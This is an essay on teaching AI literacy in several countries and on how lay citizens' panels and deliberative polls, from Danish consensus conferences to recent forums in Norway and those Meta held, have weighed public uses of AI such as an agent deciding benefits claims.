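China has gone further than Europe or the United States in making AI part of the school curriculum. Since September 2025, Beijing's education authority has required primary and secondary schools to give every pupil at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, either as a separate subject or within others. The minimum is only 12 minutes a week over a 40-week school year, but it includes children whose parents would not have enrolled them in a coding club.

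China's 2025 national guidance has younger children try out AI applications, lower secondary pupils learn how they work and older pupils build projects. It lists values alongside knowledge, skills and ways of thinking. The national information technology curriculum has a lower secondary module on AI and the "smart society", which covers ethics and safety. Pupils therefore hear about AI's social consequences, but they learn about its governance mainly as rules they must follow, such as the ministry's ban on primary pupils using open-ended text generators on their own.

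In Finland, the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course open to anyone, in 2018. It includes exercises on probability but requires no programming or advanced mathematics. The university later aimed to train 1 per cent of EU citizens, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*. That would be about 4.5 million people. By 2023 more than a million people around the world had signed up, though that figure doesn't measure how many finished the course.

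Five of the six chapters of *Elements of AI*, a University of Helsinki course, explain what AI is and how it works, including search, probability, machine learning and neural networks. The last covers implications such as biased algorithms, faked images, privacy and changes to work. Students learn why a system trained on past decisions tends to repeat the prejudices in them. A separate Helsinki course, *Ethics of AI*, covers accountability, transparency and human rights, but students have to seek it out.

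Researchers seldom test what people have learned from these efforts, so it is hard to say how well they work. *A Systematic Review of AI Literacy Scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, of which 13 ask people to rate themselves and only three give them tasks. *Creation and Evaluation of a Pretertiary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Curriculum* (Chiu et al., 2022) describes a typical evaluation, in which 335 secondary pupils in Hong Kong completed questionnaires before and after a new AI course. Afterwards, the pupils felt more competent and had a more positive attitude to learning about AI.

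That result is useful if the aim is to get teenagers interested, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because confidence doesn't always match knowledge, as the Rutgers survey found among daily users. It is harder still to measure whether a course helps people judge a public question about AI, and the Hong Kong questionnaires were not designed to measure this. PISA's longer tasks, in which pupils work through a simulated situation with several tools, should at least produce better evidence of skill than self-ratings do.

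### The most neglected part

In *AI Literacy* (July 2026), Lund and Teel argue that the usual programmes train people to be good consumers of AI. They draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who objected to schooling in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive pupils as if in a bank. In their view, someone who can write a good prompt and catch a false answer is still working within a system that other people designed. They propose three kinds of learning. Contextual use means using AI for one's own purposes while knowing what shapes its answers. Critical interrogation means asking whose assumptions those answers contain and what they leave out. Participatory governance, which they call the most neglected, means knowing how governments regulate AI, which interests influence its development and how people can intervene, for example by answering a public consultation or organising at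 work.

Lund and Teel support the charge with four frameworks, from the Labor Department, UNESCO, Penn State University, and the Commission and the OECD. For the last, they cite only a World Economic Forum article (2025) that promoted the draft. The final version addresses some of their criticism, since it has pupils consider whose interests an AI system serves, but it does not address the complaint about governance. They also say that the institutions behind AI literacy curricula are typically the ones that create AI systems, but none of their four examples was published by an AI company. Industry does have influence, though it is less direct. Rowe notes that CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the European framework, and the American order calls for partnerships with AI companies.

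A pupil who knows how a law passes can work out some of how AI is used in government. But she won't learn from general civics lessons that a public body may buy a decision system from a company that keeps its workings secret, or that an official may be unable to explain a refusal he has signed. Someone has to connect civics with AI, and Data & Society, the American research institute that published *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era*, is trying to do so with a programme called AI Civics. It teaches people about their rights and about collective action, using the examples of workers who bargain over AI and residents who contest permits for data centres.

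Such teaching risks settling questions that pupils should decide for themselves. Lund and Teel want people to resist the assumptions built into AI systems, and Data & Society wants to build democratic power over the institutions that make these systems. Many citizens may share these aims, but a course should not take them for granted. A pupil who thinks an AI agent would treat claimants more fairly than a tired official should be able to finish the course still thinking so, with better reasons. Lund and Teel present a theory, and nobody has yet shown that their kind of teaching produces more capable citizens.

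### The deficit model

Some officials seem to hope that education will also make the public friendlier to AI. At a June event for the competition winners, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called AI "a magical technology" that needs demystifying (Deseret News, 2026). Trump's order similarly links early exposure with demystification and curiosity.

Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the belief that public doubt about science comes from ignorance and that facts will remove it. Critics coined the term, and few people explicitly defend the model, but many information campaigns make little sense without it.

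There is strong evidence against the idea that people doubt science, or disagree about it, mainly because they know too little. Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts viewed science only slightly more favourably. On divisive subjects, knowledge can even increase disagreement. Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults about climate change and found that the most scientifically literate were the most polarised, not the least, as the ignorance explanation would predict. The more literate respondents were apparently better at finding support for what their own side already believed.

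Doubt can also be well founded. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the British government restricted sheep sales in Cumbria, and its scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks. They based this on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay, but the Cumbrian hills are largely acid peat, from which grass keeps absorbing it. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that their distrust came less from ignorance of radiation than from the experts having been wrong, sounded certain and ignored what farmers knew about the hills. Claimants who distrust an automated benefits system may likewise know something about irregular wages or shared households that its designers missed.

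Knowing more about AI may even make people less keen to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical than others did. They were also more likely to find it magical. If that is what attracts them, Kratsios may find that demystifying AI makes it less appealing to some people.

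Parts of the deficit model still hold. The correlation that Allum and colleagues found is small but positive. Facts also matter a great deal when a decision depends on them, such as whether to trust a chatbot's answer. Narrow skills seem teachable too. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues cite research in which people who had already seen common manipulation tactics were better at resisting them.

Political knowledge may help people use scientific knowledge. Sturgis and Allum (2004) analysed British survey data and found that the link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science depended partly on how much a person knew about politics. This gives some indirect support to Lund and Teel, because it suggests that people interpret technical facts using what they know about who is in charge. A government that teaches both science and politics should expect better-grounded opinions about AI, including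 some it may disagree with.

### Chatbots as civics teachers

Many adults who will never take a course on AI still ask chatbots about politics. In the AP-NORC poll before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21 per cent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. That would be more than 50 million people in a country with over 260 million adults.

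Chatbots can get even simple practical matters wrong, and someone given an outdated registration deadline could miss the chance to vote. Ordinary AI literacy helps prevent this, because a voter who has learned to verify answers can look up the deadline on the election office's website in a minute.

Checking an answer is much harder when the question is which candidate has the better policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. The models changed minds, at least for a while, mostly by making many factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These results contrast with the evidence from the deficit model's critics that facts often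 fail to persuade people.

The models in that experiment had instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually lack. But every commercial chatbot's maker has something to gain from its answers about AI regulation. A citizen who asks a chatbot whether the law should restrict AI companies is using a product of one of those companies, which chose what kinds of answer to reward in training. The answer may not favour the company, but the citizen has no easy way to tell. The European framework includes an activity in which older pupils examine screenshots of chatbots for signs that an app is designed to persuade them, such as excessive agreement. A small extension of this activity could cover what chatbots tell pupils about their makers.

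### Should an AI agent refuse a benefits claim?

Public authority is the power to make decisions that bind people whether or not they agree. Suppose a benefits office proposes to give some of it to an AI agent, which would refuse claims without a person checking them first. Judging by what each programme contains, a graduate could contribute something like this:

| Who learned what | What they could say | What they would still need to learn |
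|---|---|---|
| Pupil under the European framework | The agent may treat some groups unfairly, and some steps need human judgement | Who may hand over a public power, and how claimants can appeal |
| Pupil prepared for the PISA test | Whether a news story or advertisement about the agent is credible | When officials should rely on such an agent at all |
| Office clerk trained under Article 4 | What tends to go wrong with this system in this office | Whether the office should have bought it |
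| Worker trained on the US Labor Department's five areas | How to instruct the agent and check its output | What a refused claimant is owed |
| Pupil in Beijing | How the agent works, and some ethical and safety concerns | How a citizen could challenge its use |
| *Elements of AI* student | Why an agent trained on old refusals may repeat their mistakes | Who answers for those mistakes |
| Student of Lund and Teel's proposed curriculum | Whose interests the agent serves, and where to object | How much delay human checks would cause, and whether to accept it |

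Several of these people would be useful in the same discussion. The clerk knows how the system fails, the Helsinki student can explain why, and Lund and Teel's student would ask who signed the contract. A good teacher could also teach a European class much more than its row in the table lists.

As a small first step, teachers could replace the everyday tasks in the four-corners exercise with "approving a benefits claim", "refusing one" and "hearing the appeal". Pupils who put all three in the same corner would have to explain why a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal deserve the same treatment. The teacher could then tell them that checking every refusal would add three weeks to each claim, and see which pupils change corners.

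## The arguments for and against deliberation by randomly chosen citizens

Even a well-taught class will not settle how long a benefits claimant should wait for a human check, because most of the people who live with the answer left school years ago. Supporters of mini-publics want to put such questions to a small group of adults chosen by lottery, and to treat what they conclude as better guidance than a poll. Their argument has five steps:

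1. AI imposes large risks and changes on everyone.
2. People whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
3. Elections and polls do not produce considered judgements about AI.
4. A group chosen by lottery can produce them, given time and balanced evidence.
5. The group's conclusions therefore deserve weight in public decisions.

Philosophers argue mostly about the conclusion, while most of the practical trouble comes from the lottery.

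### Why everyone should have a say

Much of the change that AI brings is voluntary, so the claim that it imposes things on everyone is too broad. Someone who dislikes chatbots can ignore them, and nobody held a vote on washing machines, which also changed how most households live. The claim does hold for public services, for shared data and for any accident large enough to reach people who never used the system. A benefits claimant, for example, cannot take her claim to a rival office. People also often bear the consequences of choices that others make freely, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about personal data. An old man who tells his AI companion about the money his son sends him reveals his son's finances as well as his own, and nobody asked the son. Because one person's data so often exposes another's, the paper proposes "consent assemblies",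 randomly chosen groups that would hear from the company and others, then decide on everyone's behalf whether to permit a use of data and on what conditions.

Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example in 1974 of a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her answer matters enormously to all four, but none of them gets a vote. A company might likewise argue that it alone should decide how to design its product. That seems reasonable for the look of a chat window, but much less so for a system that refuses people money they are owed by law. The principle that affected people should have a say also creates a problem for national assemblies, because one country's decisions about AI affect people in other countries, who had no chance of being selected.

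In an election, a voter gets one choice to cover taxes, hospitals, immigration and AI. The many Americans who trust neither party on AI can hardly use their vote to express a view on it. Elections don't lead most voters to a considered judgement on AI, and polls measure opinions without giving people a chance to work through them. Some parliaments may reach a considered judgement, because legislators can question witnesses and study a bill for months.

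### Whom the lottery misses

If 5 per cent of the population belongs to some minority, each randomly drawn seat has a 0.95 probability of going to someone outside it, so the chance that a group of *n* people includes no one from the minority is 0.95^n. A group with only one member from the minority isn't much better off, because that person has to speak for everyone like them.

| People drawn | Chance of nobody from the minority | Chance of one person at most |
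|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49% | 85% |
| 24 | 29% | 66% |
| 40 | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |

Organisers can reserve seats for a minority if they know beforehand which one matters. When the topic is automated benefits, it might be people whose wages change every week, but electoral registers don't show who they are.

Chance also affects close votes. If 55 per cent of the population would support a rule after deliberating, a perfectly random assembly of 101 people would still reject it about one time in six. If 60 per cent would support it, the risk falls to about 2 per cent. A government that receives a recommendation passed by 53 votes to 48 therefore learns that the public would probably be divided, but little about which side would win.

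### Who accepts the invitation

These figures assume that everyone who is invited comes, but in practice most people decline. If organisers invite 10,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI, and worried people accept at a rate of 6 per cent and the rest at 3 per cent, the pool will contain 300 worried volunteers and 150 others. Two thirds of the pool will then be worried. Sending more invitations doesn't correct this, since a million would produce the same proportion.

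Organisers usually correct the pool of volunteers with quotas on age, sex and education, but whether that helps depends on why people volunteered. Suppose organisers invite equal numbers of women and men, 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are worried about AI, and worry doubles the chance of accepting. Then 75 per cent of the women who volunteer will be worried, as will 57 per cent of the men. Selecting equal numbers of each would hardly help, because 66 per cent of the assembly would be worried, compared with 67 per cent of the volunteers and 50 per cent of the people invited.

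Suppose instead that education affects whether people accept. Half the population has a degree, graduates accept at 6 per cent and everyone else at 3 per cent, and worry makes no difference among people with the same level of education. If 60 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of the rest are worried, then 50 per cent of the population is worried, but 53 per cent of the pool is. A quota on education brings the share back to exactly 50 per cent.

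| What doubles the chance of accepting | Worried people in the population | In the pool of volunteers | After the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being worried about AI | 50% | 67% | 66% (quota on sex) |
| Having a degree | 50% | 53% | 50% (quota on education) |

Quotas correct a bias only to the extent that it comes from characteristics the organisers count. They could count worry about AI by asking about it on the reply form, much as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change. The assembly would then have the right proportion of worried people, but those who give up several weekends may still differ from those who don't, perhaps because they trust the government more or enjoy meetings. Compulsory service, as for juries, would come closest to removing the problem, but a democracy would need a strong reason to force people to spend their weekends on AI policy.

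### Whether ordinary people are up to it

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters are too ignorant or biased to hold power over others. He compares them to jurors who convict a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant could rightly complain, and Brennan thinks citizens who must obey laws that inattentive voters brought about can too. He would consider giving more political power to people who know more, for example through extra votes for those who pass a test.

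Some of this applies to elections but not to mini-publics. Voters have little reason to study the issues, because one vote almost never decides an election. Even if every other voter were equally likely to vote either way, a single vote would break a tie in an electorate of 30 million about once in 7,000 elections. In an assembly of 101, the chance is about 8 per cent, and members also have paid time and experts to question. Brennan's doubts about bias are harder to answer. He cites research in which discussion pushed groups towards extremes or let high-status people dominate. Many of those groups had no facilitator and heard no opposing evidence, so the research is a good reason to run panels carefully, but it doesn't show that careful panels fail.

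Landemore comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that a group's performance depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able each of them is. When the group is estimating a number, this follows from arithmetic. The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the spread of their guesses (the average squared distance from their mean).

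Suppose a panel wants to know how many of every 100 automated refusals are mistaken, and the true figure is 10. An official guesses 4, a software supplier 8 and an advice worker 18. Their squared errors are 36, 4 and 64, which average about 35. The squared error of the group's average guess equals this figure minus the variance of the guesses, which is also about 35, so the group's average is exactly right. A real group's average is rarely exact, but whenever the guesses differ, its squared error is smaller than the members' average squared error.

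Diversity helps less when everyone has the same misleading information. If all three have read the supplier's brochure and guess 1, 3 and 5, their average is 3. The squared errors now average about 52, and averaging the guesses removes only the spread, which is under 3. This is also an argument against relying on experts. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, remarks that on a complex issue real experts would seem a better choice than lay people with a few days' training. But experts who trained together may all make the same mistake, as government scientists did about the Cumbrian hills.

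Landemore's argument applies only to questions with a right answer that the group can approach. The question of how often refusals are mistaken has one. It is less clear that the question of how many weeks of delay a fairer decision is worth has one, and Brennan's experts have no obvious advantage in answering it either. So the case for lay competence is good as long as members can draw on different experience and nobody controls everything they read.

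### Who chooses the question and the witnesses

Organisers have considerable influence over an assembly through the question they set and the witnesses they choose. The question "How should the benefits office use AI?" assumes that the office should use it. Many experts on advanced AI work for the companies that sell it, so even an honest organiser will struggle to find independent witnesses. A dishonest organiser can also pick a weak spokesman for the side he dislikes.

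The Danish consensus conference deals with part of this problem by giving the panel some of the organisers' power. In the consensus conferences that spread to Europe, lay members help to frame the questions and choose which experts give evidence. The format's origins are slightly suspect because, according to the Open University, the National Institute of Health in the United States used such conferences to make medical practices socially acceptable when scientific expertise could not settle the matter.

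*The Danish Consensus Conference* describes how consensus conferences worked in Denmark. Between 12 and 16 citizens spent two weekends preparing, then questioned stakeholders and policymakers in public and wrote a joint document without settling disagreements by majority vote. The Danish Board of Technology, which the government set up in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies, held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved the board.

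A Danish consensus conference met in March 1999 to consider genetically modified food. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) records that the 14 members saw few if any advantages in such food at the time, but did not want a ban. They asked for strict rules on health and the environment, full information for consumers and measures against monopolies. They also wanted more public research money, so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they were supposed to control. That last recommendation could go into a report on AI today almost unchanged, and it seems very unlikely that an organiser who favoured the companies planted it.

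Fourteen people is very few, as the arithmetic above shows. A document that everyone has to accept may also hide disagreement, since a member who is alone in her doubts will feel some pressure to drop them. Letting members choose the experts doesn't help much if they choose from a short list. An organiser could test directly whether the briefing decided the result by running two panels, with materials written by rival groups, and comparing them, though this would roughly double the cost.

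### What went wrong with "GM Nation?"

Britain held a public debate about GM crops, called "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. It was far bigger than anything the Danes had tried, and anyone could join in. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes six regional events and between 400 and 700 local meetings, on a budget of £500,000. The government ran a review of the science and a study of the economics alongside the debate. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) records that the government had promised to take lay views into account as well as those of its expert advisers.

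*Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), on the campaign site GMWatch, reprints an extract from the official report that gives the results from 36,557 public feedback forms. Of the respondents, 54 per cent never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. The organisers looked for signs of a coordinated campaign and found hardly any. In a sample of 200 forms, three contained an identical list of questions.

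The respondents were still not typical. Straight after the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a sample of 1,363 people that matched the population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. On questions that the forms and the survey put in similar terms, the gap was very uneven:

| Statement | Agreed on the open forms | Agreed in the representative survey |
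|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The volunteers and the general public had much the same worries, but they differed over whether GM crops might also do some good. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the two sets of answers and found a fragmented public, with a lot of ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The volunteers' forms outnumbered the interviews by 27 to one, but that did not make the volunteers representative of the public.

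The organisers also convened ten small groups of people with no strong involvement in the issue, who met twice, two weeks apart. These groups were closer to a mini-public, although the organisers did not choose their members by national lottery. As participants learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. They ended up wanting delay, whereas over half of the open respondents wanted no GM crops at all. The Danish panel had taken a similar middle position. The choice of participants probably explains more of this moderation than deliberation does, since the representative survey found plenty of ambivalence among people who hadn't deliberated.

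Politicians then used the figures carelessly. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested and accept one GM maize in principle, with conditions. Her opposition counterpart, John Whittingdale, told the Commons that the debate had shown 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial GM crops. He asked "What was the point of having that debate" if ministers ignored it, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed the debate had never meant it as a referendum. Both could make their arguments because the government had promised only to take views into account, without saying what that would involve.

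The maize was never grown commercially in Britain. *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reported that Bayer, its maker, withdrew it at the end of the month because the conditions would make it unprofitable. Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted, but it is difficult to say how much the debate contributed, because Beckett based her decision mainly on field trials of the effects on wildlife.

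Because "GM Nation?" didn't use sortition, it is poor evidence against it. It is more useful for showing what happens when participants aren't chosen at random, and how little a debate settles when nobody has agreed how its results will count.

### Obeying people one never chose

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would object to letting randomly chosen citizens decide even if the lottery worked perfectly, the members were competent and the briefing was fair. In her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts* she argues that giving such a "mini-public" binding power requires everyone else to defer to it blindly. She had set out the reasoning three years earlier as a dilemma. People defend mini-publics either by the quality of their deliberation, which she calls the filter, or by their likeness to the population, which she calls the mirror, and she thinks neither defence can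 justify handing them power.

If deliberation matters because it filters opinion, there is no particular reason to use a cross-section of citizens. Organisers might get better decisions from experts, from a group that included some foreigners, or from one that left out people with a bias, as courts do when they select a jury. And if unfiltered opinion should not count, it is hard to justify holding elections.

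The members' resemblance to the population does not by itself give a citizen reason to trust their decision, because an assembly that resembles the population also reproduces its disagreements. If an assembly votes 62 to 38 to let an AI system refuse benefits claims, a woman who wasn't there cannot assume that she would have voted with the majority, since the minority heard the same evidence. She could read the transcripts and make up her mind, but then she would be trusting her own judgement rather than the members'. Deliberation also changes the members, as it is meant to, and the more it changes them, the less they resemble everybody else. Lafont calls it usurpation when such a group claims to speak for the people.

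Lafont also gives a practical warning, in response to an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a politician exploits a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. Pettit would protect sentencing policy by giving it to a commission that includes ordinary citizens. Lafont answers that Europeans resist calls for the death penalty because most of them have settled the question for themselves. Leaving the decision to a better-informed commission would keep the public as easy to stir up as before. Similarly, the public could be stirred up against a rule on automated benefits that 100 people had carefully worked out, the first time a newspaper found a claimant harmed by the rule.

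Several critics think Lafont draws the choice between full endorsement and blind deference too starkly. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that no real society will endorse all its laws unanimously, and that people can reasonably use someone else's judgement in many ways without following it blindly. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the public could examine a proposal before it became law. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, responds to her critics by distinguishing political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The distinction matters because a patient who takes a pill without having read the trials lacks information but can still change doctors, while someone subject to an assembly's binding decisions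 has no similar remedy.

Most of these replies do not answer Lafont's objection when a mini-public has the final word. In a consent assembly, for example, a woman who objects to a company training AI on her messages would be bound by other people's consent. She could be given a right to opt out, but that would not protect her when the data is also about someone else.

The objection is much weaker against a panel that only advises, and Lafont herself sees good uses for one. If a representative group changes its mind after hearing the evidence, a minority that has argued for the group's new view for years can point to the change and ask everyone else to reconsider. On this view, the panel's conclusions deserve a response from officials and the public. A referendum afterwards would let the public make the final decision, but Lafont notes that voters who don't know the panel's reasons will decide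 on the same raw opinions as before.

### Parliament's prior claim

Elected members have an authority that randomly chosen citizens lack, because voters can remove them from office. A citizens' assembly has disbanded by the time its advice turns out badly, so voters can't hold its members to account in the same way. Defenders of parliaments can also argue that if MPs are handling AI poorly, the remedy is to elect better MPs or give the current ones more staff.

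The Danish experience suggests that citizen panels and elected parliaments can work together. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and concluded that public participation should help representative institutions assess technology, not replace them. After the 1987 conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. The order of events doesn't prove that the citizens caused this decision, but they were heard without anyone having to give up authority.

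Parliaments also may not always use the authority they have. When Beckett announced her decision on GM crops, the Liberal Democrat Andrew George complained that ministers had promised a debate and a vote and then decided without either. Ministers had left out both randomly chosen citizens and elected representatives, so that case did not involve a choice between the two. An assembly that reports publicly to a committee of MPs might give those MPs something they could use to hold ministers to account.

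### Asking too early or too late

These arguments do not settle when to convene a panel. In *The social control of technology*, the British technology scholar David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control" facing any society that wants to steer a new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but cannot foresee what it will do. Later they can see the harm, but by then the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the smog.

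By the time of the "GM Nation?" debate, companies had been selling GM foods in Britain since the mid-1990s and opinions had hardened. Yet the debate was also too early to draw on some of the evidence. TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) summarises the findings of a Commons committee, which complained that the economic study, the science review and the results of the field trials all came out too late to inform the discussion.

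Some British researchers concluded that the public should be involved "upstream", before a technology has important uses or fixed opponents. This is hard when few people know what the technology is. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that in January 2004 only 19 per cent of people in a British survey could give any definition of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Workshops a month earlier were more encouraging. Participants were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and asked which institutions could be trusted to control the technology, a sensible question at any stage and one that people can ask without much technical knowledge.

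Collingridge's dilemma is less severe than he suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of experience and finds that regulators have often coped. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators acted, but exhaust gases were a familiar kind of hazard, and later rules reduced them. With nuclear power and aviation, regulators knew less about what might go wrong, so they compensated with layers of precaution at a limited number of sites. The article considers AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology harder to regulate because each name covers many different activities, and regulators struggle to define what they are regulating.

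That variety means some AI systems are at the late end of the dilemma and others are at the early end. Chatbots are already part of daily life, and a panel that wanted to change how they work would face opposition from companies and customers with a great deal to lose. AI agents with the power to refuse a benefits claim are at an earlier stage, when a government can still easily reject them but nobody can tell a panel how they will behave after five years of use.

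Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A panel can ask for such decisions without making forecasts. It could let the benefits office try an AI agent for a year on condition that the office keeps its trained staff, records every refusal and signs no contract it can't leave. The same members could return at the end of the year to review the records.

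## What citizens concluded when they deliberated about AI

Norwegians have already deliberated about decisions similar to those made in the benefits office. In June and September 2022, researchers asked citizens whether the state should use AI to help the welfare agency, NAV, choose which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work. They asked the same about settling refugees and granting parole. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions. Later exercises on other continents mostly produced a similar shift, although people who became more positive about AI often wanted firmer control over it as well.

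### Measuring what deliberation changes

To estimate the effect of a deliberative poll, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

*effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)*

The Norwegian experiment had 118 participants and 89 controls, who answered on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The participants' average answer on parole rose from 3.6 to 4.5, moving from mild opposition to mild support, while the control group became very slightly more opposed.

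| Use of AI | Participants' change | Controls' change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | +0.95 | +0.07 | +0.88 |
| Granting parole | +0.90 | −0.07 | +0.97 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | +0.86 | +0.06 | +0.80 |

These estimates use the averages in the supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). The paper's own statistical model gives effects between 0.85 and 1.00, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

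The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. In Norway the groups were similar at the start, except that the participants knew slightly more about AI. Neither group was quite representative of the Norwegian population. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207 of them. Of those recruited, 61 per cent had a higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. Voters were also overrepresented. Reweighting the answers by age, gender and county made almost no difference to the results, but it did not correct for education.

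The estimate also reflects the combined effect of everything participants did. They read a briefing, talked in small groups, voted on which questions to put to a panel of experts and listened to the answers. Afterwards they rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Arnesen and colleagues link the growth in support to the growth in knowledge. That may be right, but the experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show whether one caused the other. Participants might have become more supportive because they learned how NAV chooses people now, because others in their group seemed relaxed about the idea, or because the experts sounded sensible. Both events also took place before ChatGPT came out, when few participants could have had much experience of AI.

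Dropouts make it harder to keep the deliberation and control groups alike. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, held a deliberative poll on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis that draws on Meta's forums, describes assignment to the two groups as random. But *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 39 per cent of the 3,974 people invited to deliberate ended up as participants, whereas 74 per cent of the 1,502 people assigned to the control group stayed in it. The people who stayed in each group may therefore differ, even if they were assigned at random.

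Small samples are another limit. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national poll on regulating AI that the lab held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and what the developers of such systems and the organisations using them should be liable for. This is the American exercise most similar to the benefits case. If about half of each group backed a proposal and researchers compared only the final answers, the gap between participants and controls would have to reach about 18 points in Colorado, and about 9 in the national sample, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's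 first and final answers narrows these margins, because most people don't switch sides, but a poll of 52 people can still detect only large shifts.

### Chatbots, agents and glasses

At Meta's 2023 forum, 1,545 people spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. The pollster YouGov recruited them from its online panels, whose members sign up voluntarily, and weighted the results to match each country's population. Participants met by video in 166 small groups, according to *Science and Technology* from CDDRL (the Stanford centre that houses the lab), and questioned experts between sessions. Some of the clearest results concerned how a chatbot may use what people have told it. The table shows the share of participants in favour before and after the forum, not adjusted for any change in the control group.

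| A chatbot should use | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Past conversations, if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| The user's online activity, with permission | 84% → 83% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 80% | 68% → 71% |

Opinion in all four countries shifted in the same direction on letting a chatbot use past conversations. The countries stayed far apart on the more intrusive idea of letting it look at what a person does online. When that proposal didn't mention permission, 65 per cent of Brazilians still favoured it after deliberating, compared with 32 per cent of Germans.

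Participants became more cautious on some questions, but Americans became less strict about how often chatbots should identify themselves. Before the event, a third of American participants wanted a chatbot to tell users that it was a bot in every reply, the most popular option. Afterwards only 19 per cent did, and most of the others preferred an occasional reminder or a single notice at sign-up. Very few participants in any country thought that users didn't need to be told at all. Participants seem to have kept the principle of disclosure but rejected a version that would have made chatbots tiresome to use, which is roughly what Yankelovich meant by accepting the consequences of an opinion.

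Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000. The 19 proposals covered questions such as what an agent should remember and how much it should do without asking. Participants preferred agents that let users make active choices over ones with a default setting. They also preferred agents that asked clarifying questions before answering. They were less comfortable with an agent that completed tasks without telling its user what it had done. They thought it more acceptable for an agent to help someone with a real-life relationship if the other person knew.

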